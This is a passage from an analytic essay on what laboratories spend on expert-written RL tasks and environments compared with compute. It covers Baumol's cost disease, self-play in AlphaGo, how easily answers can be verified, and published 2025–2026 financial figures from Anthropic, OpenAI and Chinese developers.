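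The evidence on cheap tasks is mixed. *RLVE* (2025) compares tasks generated by programs with DeepMath-103K, a curated set of mathematics problems that took about $138,000 and 127,000 hours of chip time to build. The generated tasks improved a model with 1.5 billion weights by about 2 points more than the curated set did. But if the curated set has about 103,000 problems, as its name suggests, each cost only a little over a dollar in cash. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a $2,000 task written by a specialist would have done better.

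Laboratories also can't easily tell which tasks to spend the most on. Bai and colleagues found that developers' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted how many tokens a model would use on a problem. About 7 percent of the problems rated as taking a person under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

### A lower estimate from Redwood Research

Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made much the same argument two weeks later without having seen the Mechanize essay. He guessed that a long attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1, and that a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. He thought a laboratory could reasonably spend an amount within the same order of magnitude on the environment.

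Greenblatt agreed with the direction of the Mechanize essay but thought it overstated the average spending a year ahead by "maybe 10x or more". He expected companies to train on many smaller tasks and to use fewer reasoning tokens on most of them, though he conceded that much of the gap closes for the hardest software tasks. He also expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute. He argued that companies already have an industrial process for buying more chips but can't scale up spending on good environments nearly as quickly.

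Even his version allows for a lot of expert labor. He thought a company could plausibly spend a twentieth of its budget on environments, which could easily be a billion dollars for the largest companies. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each (roughly an hour of a decent software engineer's time) or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Developers often build similar environments in batches, so they could justify a good deal of work on each batch.

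Greenblatt argued mainly against expecting a sudden jump in capability once laboratories got better environments. He thought laboratories had already been improving them in 2024 and 2025, and that this work had helped produce the existing trend. The same reasoning counts against expecting higher spending on experts to start slowing progress, since laboratories were already paying more for this work while models improved.

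### Whether enough experts are available

A billion dollars at $100 an hour pays for 10 million hours, or about 5,000 people working full time for a year, a small number compared with the millions of professional programmers. Laboratories don't have to wait for universities to train new programmers or lawyers, because they can pay existing ones to work on tasks part-time. Investors seem to expect this market to grow. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor, which sells such work, reached a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026. Its chief executive, who is not a neutral observer, says that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve.

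Attracting more people may require higher pay. If a 1 percent raise brings in 2 percent more hours, doubling the hours requires a raise of about 41 percent and increases the total bill 2.8-fold. The raise could well be smaller for software engineers, and it could be much larger for a narrow specialty with a few hundred practitioners.

Several laboratories can also share the cost of writing a task. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that vendors sell the same environments to multiple laboratories and that an additional sale costs almost nothing. Because tasks lose value as models improve, it adds, vendors have a reason to sell to as many customers as they can early on. Barber and Denain heard that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Vendors can also recombine parts. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes combining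 a copy of the messaging program Slack with a browser and a code editor to make a more realistic software task.

Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to manage experts than to recruit them. A laboratory researcher said it was hard to motivate contractors, to find people to oversee their work, and to make sure they weren't handing in answers from a language model. One founder said his company couldn't earn more because it was hard to make more tasks at the required quality. Huzzle Labs, a vendor, advertises a network of more than 300,000 experts but an output of "thousands" of tasks a month. These figures come from marketing material, and weak demand could also explain the gap, but they fit the interviewees' account.

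If the main shortage is of people who can judge and organize other people's work, higher pay for task writers won't help much in the short run. Companies can train more of these people, so the shortage limits the yearly growth of expert output more than its eventual size. A laboratory that doubles its compute budget every year could still be unable to double its supply of good tasks.

### What a stable share would cost

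If spending on experts and spending on compute rise in proportion, labor's share of the cost, *s*, stays constant, and labor slows progress by roughly that share. If the price of compute falls 30% a year and the price of expert labor rises 5%, as in the earlier worked example, the cost of a given gain is multiplied each year by 0.7^(1−*s*) × 1.05^*s*.

The result depends on whether Greenblatt or Mechanize is closer to the truth, and on how much of a model's compute goes to RL. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that RL used 17 percent of total compute for one family of open models, not counting some of the data generation, and predicts that this share will grow. The table uses the 17 percent figure and counts only spending on RL tasks as labor.

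| Spending on tasks | Labor's share of RL spending | Yearly fall in cost, RL only | Labor's share of all spending | Yearly fall in cost, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of RL compute | 9% | 27% | 2% | 29% |
| Equal to RL compute | 50% | 14% | 15% | 26% |

If spending on experts were a tenth of spending on RL compute, it would barely slow progress. If the two were equal, the cost of RL gains would fall about half as fast each year, and so would the cost of improving the model overall if nearly all compute went to RL. Expert labor would then still be affordable, but it would no longer be a small input.

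Longer attempts can keep labor's share of costs stable as chips get cheaper, but only if attempts lengthen as fast as token prices fall. Suppose a task requires $500 of expert labor and $2,400 of compute, making labor 17 percent of the total. If token prices fall tenfold a year and attempts lengthen only fivefold, compute cost per task halves each year, and labor's share reaches 45 percent after two years. If attempts lengthen at the same rate but token prices only halve each year, compute cost per task grows to $15,000 after two years, and labor's share drops to 3 percent.

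## The case that models will take over writing their own training data

The two cases so far assume that people go on writing the tasks. A more optimistic view is that paying experts is temporary, because each model can do more of the work of making training data than the one before it. Laboratories would gradually replace expert hours with chip hours, and the cost of making data would fall along with the cost of computing. Greenblatt describes a possible feedback loop in which AIs build their own training environments and get better at building them by training in them. He thinks this could in principle make progress accelerate, though he doesn't expect it to affect the overall pace much.

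The best-known precedent comes from the board game Go, where DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first relied on human experts and then stopped needing them.

### How self-play replaced human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player usually has about 250 moves to choose from. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. It predicted the expert's move correctly 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier program. Starting from this network, they built AlphaGo, which beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015.

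Imitation gave AlphaGo a good sense of which moves were worth considering, but the aim of Go is to win. DeepMind therefore had the network play earlier versions of itself and trained it to favor the moves from games it won. The improved network beat the version trained only by imitation in more than 80 percent of their games.

AlphaGo also needed a network to estimate who would win from a given position, and human games weren't enough to train it. The network memorized their results, and its error was about twice as large on new games as on the ones it had trained on. DeepMind then trained it on one position from each of 30 million self-play games, which almost closed the gap. But the network trained to imitate human players was still better than the stronger self-play network at suggesting moves for AlphaGo's search, presumably because people consider a wider range of moves.

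The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random play and had it repeat a cycle:

1. In each position, the program searches ahead. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search usually finds a better move than the network would alone.
2. The program plays both sides of the game to the end, using the moves from its searches.
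3. The rules of Go determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions move toward the search's choices and its estimates move toward the actual result.

The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger. In about three days the program played 4.9 million games and then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a copy of the network on human games. The copy was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. Silver and colleagues point out that expert data is often expensive or unavailable, and that learning from it may limit how well a program can perform.

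In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and called the program AlphaZero. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, a leading program that evaluated positions using features people had chosen and tuned by hand. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, then won 28 and drew 72 of their 100 games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. In effect, DeepMind had replaced decades of work by chess experts with a large amount of computing.

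### Why an exact rule made this possible

A game-playing program can use the rules to generate new positions and score every finished game at almost no cost. Laboratories pay task writers to do much of this work for language models. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the program's opponent improves as much as it does. But when a language model masters its coding tasks, someone has to find harder ones.

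The scoring rule has to work without human judgment. People usually finish a game of Go by agreeing on who controls which areas of the board, and Silver and colleagues note that human scoring rules are not well defined if play stops before the borders are settled. So they trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position.

Even then, the method produced narrow skill. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well. The method best suits games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole board, which is very different from a tax lawyer's work.

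Training can still take a lot of computing when an exact rule checks the answers. In pretraining, a model gets something to learn from with every token. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts this with RL on machine-checkable tasks, where a model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

Much of the work that developers want models to do falls somewhere between Go and tax law. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, and many checks can run at once. The score should also track quality closely and allow solutions to be ranked. Kinds of work differ greatly in how close they come:

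| Kind of work | What decides whether an answer is good | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Go, chess | The rules | Write down the rules once |
| Computer-checked proofs and programs | A program that checks the logic | State correctly what the proof or program must establish |
| Math with a final answer, software with tests | An answer key or a set of tests | Supply the key or tests, and judge what they miss |
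| AI research, engineering | A measurement, such as speed or accuracy | Choose the measurement and pay for the experiments |
| Legal memos, treatment plans | Expert opinion, or results that may take years | Judge the answers or write criteria for a judge |

Writing programs that software can prove correct is the task closest to Go. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), software turns a program and its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, into logical conditions and tries to prove them. The researchers froze and audited the specification so that a model could succeed only by solving the problem it was given. Ordinary software tests are less strict, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass them, though some involve much better design decisions.

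AI research has a clear measure of success, but it takes a lot of computing power. To find out whether an idea improves a language model, a laboratory has to train the model, and RL would require doing that for a huge number of ideas. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instead uses a second model to predict each experiment's result from records of earlier ones. This makes RL practical, but the predicted scores can be wrong.

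### Three ways to save expert hours

Where no exact rule exists, models can still save expert hours by judging answers, writing tasks and graders, or helping experts work faster.

Using a model to judge answers saves experts the most time when the model being trained makes many attempts at each task. Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and needs five minutes to grade an attempt. If a laboratory uses a task in five training runs with 64 attempts each, grading takes almost 27 hours and costs $4,000, more than most tasks cost to write. RL on legal memos would hardly be practical without a model as the judge. InstructGPT's reward model played the same role. But an expert still has to write the criteria, and model judges make systematic errors. According to *AutoGym* (2026), the order and length of the answers can sway their scores, which are also inconsistent.

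If models wrote tasks and graders, they would save the hours that experts spend on this work before training starts. This is hard because the instructions, the environment's starting state and the grader all have to agree. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through its screen, describes a two-stage automated process. First, a generator produces the whole task, along with a finished state that counts as success. The grader must give the starting state a 0 and the finished state a 1. A grader could pass that test and still not match the instructions, so a second stage stress-tests and repairs it.

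Automatically generated tasks can also be too easy. *AutoGym* warns that when a model writes a task in a single pass, models of similar ability can often solve it, even if its wording is complicated. According to Erdil and colleagues, generating tasks by program on a fixed budget yields more tasks, but they are less varied and their scores are less informative. In one experiment, *LegoEnv* (2026), RL in machine-built environments produced small gains that were not statistically significant.

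A model can help an expert work faster by drafting a question, looking up sources, writing the tests and trying out the grader, while the expert stays in charge and corrects the result. This speedup is the most direct challenge to the Baumol argument, which assumes that productivity in the labor-intensive sector doesn't grow. A horn quintet can't play a half-hour piece in three minutes, but a programmer with a good model may well finish a task in a tenth of the time.

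If experts' productivity grows at a rate *q*, the e^(*rt*) in Baumol's cost ratio becomes e^((*r*−*q*)*t*), where *r* is still productivity growth in the other sector. Any positive *q* slows the ratio's rise, and the rise stops if *q* reaches *r*.

Greenblatt thought in 2025 that AIs were already helping people build environments, probably substantially. He saw no particular reason to expect models to take over suddenly, because they can help build mediocre environments well before they can build excellent ones on their own. He guessed that engineers need a few days to build a good new class of environments. To do this mostly alone, a model would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at an 80 percent success rate, meaning that it succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. He expected models to reach that level in perhaps three years.

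This kind of help also makes it harder for laboratories to catch contractors who hand in a language model's unchecked answers. A contractor who uses a model to draft a task and then checks it carefully may produce the same files as one who checks nothing.

### One large saving or a continuing fall

In the long run, the size of a saving matters less than whether it continues. Suppose a task takes 10 expert hours at $150 an hour, or $1,500. A model then learns to write the draft, leaving the expert one hour of review. Labor now costs $150, and if drafting uses $30 of compute, the task costs $180.

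This saving is very large, but it happens only once. After that, if the review still takes an hour, the labor cost rises with the reviewer's wage. The table assumes that wages rise 5 percent a year, as in the earlier worked example, and leaves out the compute for drafting.

| Expert hours per task | Labor cost today | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 10 | $1,500 | $1,575 | $1,914 | $2,443 | $3,980 |
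| Drop to 1 in year 1, then stay there | $1,500 | $158 | $191 | $244 | $398 |
| Fall 20 percent every year | $1,500 | $1,260 | $627 | $262 | $46 |

The one-time drop in hours per task is cheaper for about ten years. After that the steady fall is cheaper, by a growing margin. Only the steady fall slows the growth in cost, because it offsets the rise in wages every year.

A tenfold drop in labor cost would still put off the rise in the cost of a gain for several years. In the earlier example with a fixed recipe, the cost of a gain reached a low of about $34 in year eight. If models had cut the labor cost from $20 to $2 at the start, the low would have been about $4.50, in year fourteen. Labor became 50 percent more expensive relative to compute every year in that example, so a tenfold saving offset a little under six years of that increase.

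For expert hours to keep falling, models have to do more and more of the remaining work. When a model does 90 percent of the work, the next tenfold saving requires it to do 99 percent, and the one after that 99.9 percent. Experts could reach that saving by reviewing only a sample. Reviewing every tenth task for an hour averages six minutes per task, but the laboratory then has to accept any errors in the other nine. If new tasks are harder and take three hours to review instead of one, most of an earlier saving may disappear.

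### Checking versus producing

The example assumes that an expert can check a draft in a tenth of the time it takes to write one. If checking took six hours instead of one, the labor saving would fall from 90 percent to 40. The most serious objection to the idea that models will soon write their own training data is that checking may be the part of the work that is hard to automate.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that compute and accumulated knowledge exponentially reduce the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result rises. Verification gets more expensive because feedback on longer tasks takes longer to arrive and the few people who can judge them charge more. For some tasks, checking would stop being worth the money even where it is technically possible. The paper predicts that companies using AI agents will often skip the checking to save money. A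 laboratory that can generate a million tasks for almost nothing would face a similar temptation to train on them unchecked.

Having a model check its own work isn't enough, as an example from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, shows. When agents failed a task on all four tries, the developers couldn't tell from the score whether the task was hard or its grader was broken. Sometimes the agents really were wrong. On one materials-science task, all four attempts divided by 1,000 in a unit conversion where they should have multiplied. When the grader was wrong, it had most often reached the answer in the same way as the reference solution and shared its mistake, so the reference solution passed and every correct answer failed. A model that writes both the solution and the grader is especially likely to make the same mistake in both.

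Wei would reply to this sort of worry that checking is often much easier than producing. A sudoku that takes a long time to solve can be checked in moments. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. He also gives cases where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

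Wei argues that people can often make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition math problem, and with good tests, a computer can check a program in seconds. This reply is strong for checking answers but weaker for making training data, because the keys and tests are what laboratories pay experts to write.

Someone also has to check the answer key, and sometimes that is easy too. The K2-Horizon developers put the expected answer back into the original problem, which works for an equation even if the checker doesn't know how to solve it. DeepSeek could check its model-written tests only because contestants had already written programs to run them on. A treatment plan can't be checked by substitution, and the records that could confirm it may take years to collect.

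Laboratories can generate large amounts of data in fields where answers are easy to check and keep paying experts in the others. For this reason, Wei expects AI to become much better at verifiable tasks than at others. Spending on experts would then shift toward fields such as medicine and law, where expert review is expensive and hard to speed up.

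## What laboratories pay for experts and for computing, and how the prices move

The worked example started with expert labor at an invented 20 percent of the cost of a gain in capability. The starting share matters because the larger it is, the sooner labor stops the cost from falling. Published estimates of the real share range from under 5 percent to more than 99 percent. Most of that spread comes from differences in whether people count what a laboratory paid for data or what the data would have cost to make, and whether they compare that amount with the cost of one training run or a year of research.

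### Do experts already cost more than chips?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compare the combined 2024 revenues of data-labeling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox with the combined reported computing cost of training six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Labeling revenue was 3.1 times the computing cost. They estimate that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They conclude that human data will be the bottleneck for AI progress if these trends continue.

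Two smaller cases support the estimate. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, used about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 RL samples. Zhu and Kang assume that a person would charge $100 to label each sample, so labeling would cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 annotations. At the same rate, the annotations would cost $60,000, 167 times as much as the compute. Zhu and Kang point out that even if their data estimates are ten times too high, data would still cost about 3 times as much as compute for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

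The main problem with the 3.1 ratio is that its two figures cover different things. The labeling figure is a year of sales to all customers, for all models and experiments. The compute figure covers only the final training runs of six models, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it leaves out infrastructure and the research before those runs.

Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three AI companies found that MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute in the first nine months of 2025. M1's $500,000 is about 0.4 percent of that. If MiniMax really had paid $14 million for M1's data, the bill would have been 28 times M1's $500,000 but only a tenth of the company's research compute spending for the period.

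There is also no sign that MiniMax paid anything like $14 million. Zhu and Kang describe the $100 as the price if a person had labeled each sample, rather than taking it from another model's output. The result depends almost entirely on that price. DeepMath-103K, the curated set of mathematics problems, cost a little over a dollar per problem. At that rate, M1's data would cost under $200,000, less than half the cost of the compute. At $2,000, the top of the usual range for commissioned tasks, it would cost $280 million, nearly everything MiniMax spent in those nine months. $360 is too little to train a language model from scratch, so the SkyRL-SQL figure covers only the last adjustments to an existing one.

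The 88-fold growth can't describe the whole market. Zhu and Kang attribute it largely to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue faster than any company before it. But that added about $99 million a year, and Scale alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. If the labeling companies sold $3 billion between them that year, an 88-fold rise would put their combined sales for 2023 at $34 million, and Scale would have had to grow at least 25-fold in a year. That isn't credible, because Scale had already been labeling images for self-driving cars for years. The 88 may be an average of company growth rates that gives Mercor far too much weight.

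The market is still large. Scale's revenue shows that AI developers and other customers were already spending heavily on labeling in 2024, and Scale expected to more than double its sales in 2025. Zhu and Kang also leave out the people laboratories employ directly to build tasks, which lowers their estimate. They were right to ask organizations that track compute to track human data as well, because hardly anyone tracks it.

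### The cost of writing the training text again

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write from scratch the training data for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. Even assuming very low wages, they got 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models.

The number is so large because training sets contain so many words. If a training set has a trillion words and a writer manages 500 words an hour, writing it takes two billion hours, which costs $10 billion at $5 an hour. No developer spends that money, because the books, articles and code already exist. Kandpal and Raffel call the labor "seldom paid" and argue that developers should pay for it. Their figure is a replacement cost and doesn't measure what laboratories spend.

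The Baumol argument doesn't apply to existing text, because a rise in writers' wages doesn't raise the cost of text that somebody wrote in 2009. The figure gives a sense of how much developers have saved by using old text. They save nothing when they need a problem that no one has written before, because a laboratory that commissions an RL task pays for the hours it takes to make.

### What the companies' accounts show

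Company budgets are a better guide, although none of the published ones has a line for expert data. Epoch AI's breakdown, in millions of dollars, looks like this:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included above | 86 | 48 |

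The numbers for MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, come from documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Purchases of data most likely fall under "other", along with marketing, rent and much else. If all the spending in that row had gone to experts, it would have made up 38 percent of combined spending on experts and research compute at MiniMax and 21 percent at Z.ai. The true shares must be well below that, unless the companies counted data workers as staff.

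Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's projections. Anthropic has since disclosed its own figures in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. It filed the form on October 26, 2026, and amended it a week later. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies about $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, which fits well with Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for the whole year.

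Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models, and that at most 27 percent went to serving paying customers. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure made up $18.8 billion of the company's $34.5 billion in operating expenses for the nine months to September.

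Anthropic sorts its costs by purpose into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Spending on experts is presumably in research and development, mixed with chips and salaries, but we can still estimate a rough ceiling. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives a half-year operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, so operating expenses were about $17 billion. Subtracting compute and the $3.2 billion for sales, marketing and partners leaves around $5 billion for several thousand well-paid employees and everything else the company buys, including data.

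Barber and Denain cite one figure specific to experts, a September 2025 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. That $1 billion would be 20 percent of the total if added to Anthropic's 2025 spending on research compute, and 8 percent if added to research compute spending at the early 2026 pace of about $12 billion a year.

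It's unclear whether Anthropic spent the billion dollars. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts of six or seven figures a quarter. At $1 million a quarter, spending that much in a year would take 250 contracts. A few vendors may have had much larger contracts, and some of the money may have been for other things. ForkLog's *Office AI*, which relays the same reporting, describes the money as being for building and operating copies of software, so part of it would be for computing.

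Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic held $131.7 billion at the end of June 2026. With that cash, it could spend several times as much on experts if it could find enough good work to buy.

OpenAI's accounts are no more detailed. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, obtained the audited figures, and the Financial Times verified them. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) lists the main categories as $19 billion for research and development and nearly $6 billion for sales and marketing. Barber and Denain also use a figure of $19 billion, but theirs is OpenAI's projected research compute in 2026, which excludes salaries. The Decoder (2025) traces that projection to The Information, which put training costs at over $9 billion in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026.

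### Does OpenAI expect to spend less on data?

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts OpenAI's spending on training data at $500 million "this year", falling to $200 million a year toward the end of the decade. The forecast seems to favor the view that models will soon write their own training material, and PC Gamer suggests that it could mean more training on AI-generated data. Because the article is about losses in 2026, readers could easily assume that "this year" means 2025 or 2026.

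PC Gamer's figure is almost certainly for 2024. The article's other numbers include a $14 billion loss in 2026, $44 billion of losses from 2023 to 2028, a $14 billion profit in 2029 and a cash burn of $340 million in half a year. All of them match Weinberg (2024), *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, published in The Information on October 9, 2024. Siegler's *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* quotes several of them from Weinberg's story, and The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* dates the $340 million to the first half of 2024. PC Gamer also gives OpenAI an estimated revenue of $4 billion for 2025, which was about right for 2024, but TechSpot reports $13.07 billion for 2025.

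The forecast of falling data costs is from the autumn of 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced o1, the model that Barber and Denain credit with starting the wave of RL training. But a year later, according to ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, which is growth of around 50 percent a year.

The two forecasts may not contradict each other, because they may cover different purchases. The Decoder mentions OpenAI's licensing deals with publishers when discussing data costs, and a company could spend less on news articles and more on experts such as lawyers. Nobody has published the definitions behind either number, or how much OpenAI spent on experts in 2025.

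If one has to choose, the later plan deserves more weight. In 2024, OpenAI forecast that training would cost close to $10 billion in 2026, and within a year it had nearly doubled that estimate. A company that was so far off about its largest expense probably wasn't much better at predicting how much work it would need from doctors and programmers.

Experts' share of spending may not grow under the later plan. The 2025 figures are $1 billion for experts and environments and $9 billion for training, so experts and environments make up 10 percent of the combined total. By September 2026, OpenAI was planning to spend $856 billion on compute, an average of $171 billion a year, and $262 billion on everything else between 2026 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. If compute spending in 2030 is at least that average,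 $8 billion for experts would be less than 5 percent of the two combined, although the compute figure includes serving customers. Everything other than compute, including all salaries and marketing, makes up 23 percent of the planned total.

*AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* cites a person with knowledge of the costs who said that OpenAI would spend $3 billion on training models and data in 2024. If $500 million of that was for data, data was 17 percent of the total. Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1, also for 2024, would make it 76 percent. The gap is about what one would expect if one estimate includes research compute and the other excludes it.

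### What a task costs

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed pricing said a task cost $200 to $2,000 in early 2026. One founder said that $20,000 "would be rare but possible", and such prices come up for especially complex software tasks. Environments cost extra. Barber and Denain cite SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which reported that a copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned figures of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

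An environment adds less to the price of each task when more tasks use it. With 200 tasks, the $20,000 website adds $100 to each, while the $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500. A $2,000 task in the Slack copy therefore costs $3,500 in total. Programming environments, which often hold only one task, are relatively cheap to set up.

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize predicted that laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, since each task would use about $2,400 of compute. About five months later, the usual price range that Barber and Denain report went no higher than $2,000. Greenblatt had thought the forecast for average spending was too high by a factor of ten or more, which would mean $300 or less if "a few thousand" is $3,000. A middling price in Barber and Denain's range is about $600, closer to Greenblatt's guess than to Mechanize's.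 But no one seems to have published task prices for the second half of 2026, so the forecast may have come true on time. Some tasks had already reached the predicted price if the environment is included.

Prices also depend on whether the contract is exclusive. An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one, so a task that sells for $500 to several laboratories might sell for $2,000 or more to just one. Comparing a shared price from January with an exclusive one from October would show an increase even if the work hadn't changed. Demand kept growing in 2026. The Information (2026) reported in April that Fleet, a two-year-old startup that benefits from the laboratories' demand for copies of popular applications, had reached a valuation of $750 million. But its investors may expect it to sell many tasks without expecting the price of each to rise.

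### What an expert's hour costs

Pay for AI training work varies widely by skill. Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI and others, reported that about 20 percent of its contractors earned over $90 an hour in 2025 and nearly 10 percent earned over $120, according to ForkLog. It expected top experts to earn $150 to $250 an hour within eighteen months. More general work pays less. People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models* reports that contractors who review ChatGPT conversations, partly to spot answers that are too eager to please, could earn up to $50 an hour in 2026.

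Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour before ChatGPT came out, and nearly all of the difference between their pay and these rates reflects a change in who does the work and where they live. Suppose that in 2023 a laboratory bought 90 percent of its hours from generalists at $20 and 10 percent from experts at $90, for an average of $27 an hour. By 2026 it buys half of its hours from each group, and both have had a 5 percent raise. The average is now about $58, but less than $3 of the $31 increase comes from the raises.

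Only the raises are Baumol's effect. Moving to scarcer skills also makes the next gain more expensive, but unlike raises, it can't go on forever, because there are only so many steps between a high-school graduate and a professor of medicine.

Nobody seems to have followed pay for the same kind of AI training work from 2023 to 2026. Labelbox's forecast comes closest, because it concerns people who were already near the top. If a contractor's pay went from $120 to $150 an hour in eighteen months, it would be rising 16 percent a year. If it went to $250, it would be rising 63 percent a year. Labelbox has an interest in telling experts that their pay will soar, and the people earning $250 may not be the ones who were earning $120. Still, raises near this size would have a large effect. In the worked example with a fixed recipe, the cost of a gain falls to a low of $34 after eight years if wages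 rise 5 percent a year, but only to about $55, after four or five years, if they rise 16 percent.

Laboratories have also limited how much a contractor can produce in an hour by restricting the use of AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors working on its models and that several lost their jobs for using AI. According to People Matters, the rules for these projects prohibit language models, AI writing assistants and AI translation. Mercor told 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that its agreements also forbid workers to complete assigned tasks with AI.

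This makes sense if the laboratory is paying for a person's own judgment, but an hour of this work then yields about as much in 2026 as it did in 2023, just as a string quartet still needs three hours of labor to perform the Schubert piece. A programmer who builds an RL environment with a model's help can produce more per hour as models improve. The Baumol argument therefore applies most strongly to work where the laboratory wants to know what a person thinks.

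### What computing costs

Computing gets cheaper in two ways. A laboratory may pay less to rent a chip for an hour, or pay the same for a newer chip that does more in that hour. Nordhaus's estimate that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year includes both, but it only covers the period up to 2012. Since then, demand from AI has grown large enough to affect prices.

Demand pushed computing prices up at times in 2026. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, and that capacity bought at short notice usually costs more per unit. *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses reached $10 billion in the third quarter, and that $5 billion of short-term capacity was a primary cause of its operating loss. That capacity cost significantly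 more than capacity under Anthropic's multiyear deals, though no account of the filing gives the size of the premium.

If the premium was 50 percent, the $5 billion bought as much computing as $3.3 billion would have under a long contract, and Anthropic's average price of computing rose by a fifth. That increase would cancel nearly half of a 30 percent yearly fall in prices.

The shortage may not have lasted. Around the start of December, The Information reported that OpenAI's spending was still accelerating sharply (*OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). By then it was also reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. The evidence for falling rates is one headline rather than a price series, so it doesn't show how far they fell or whether they ended the year below where they began.

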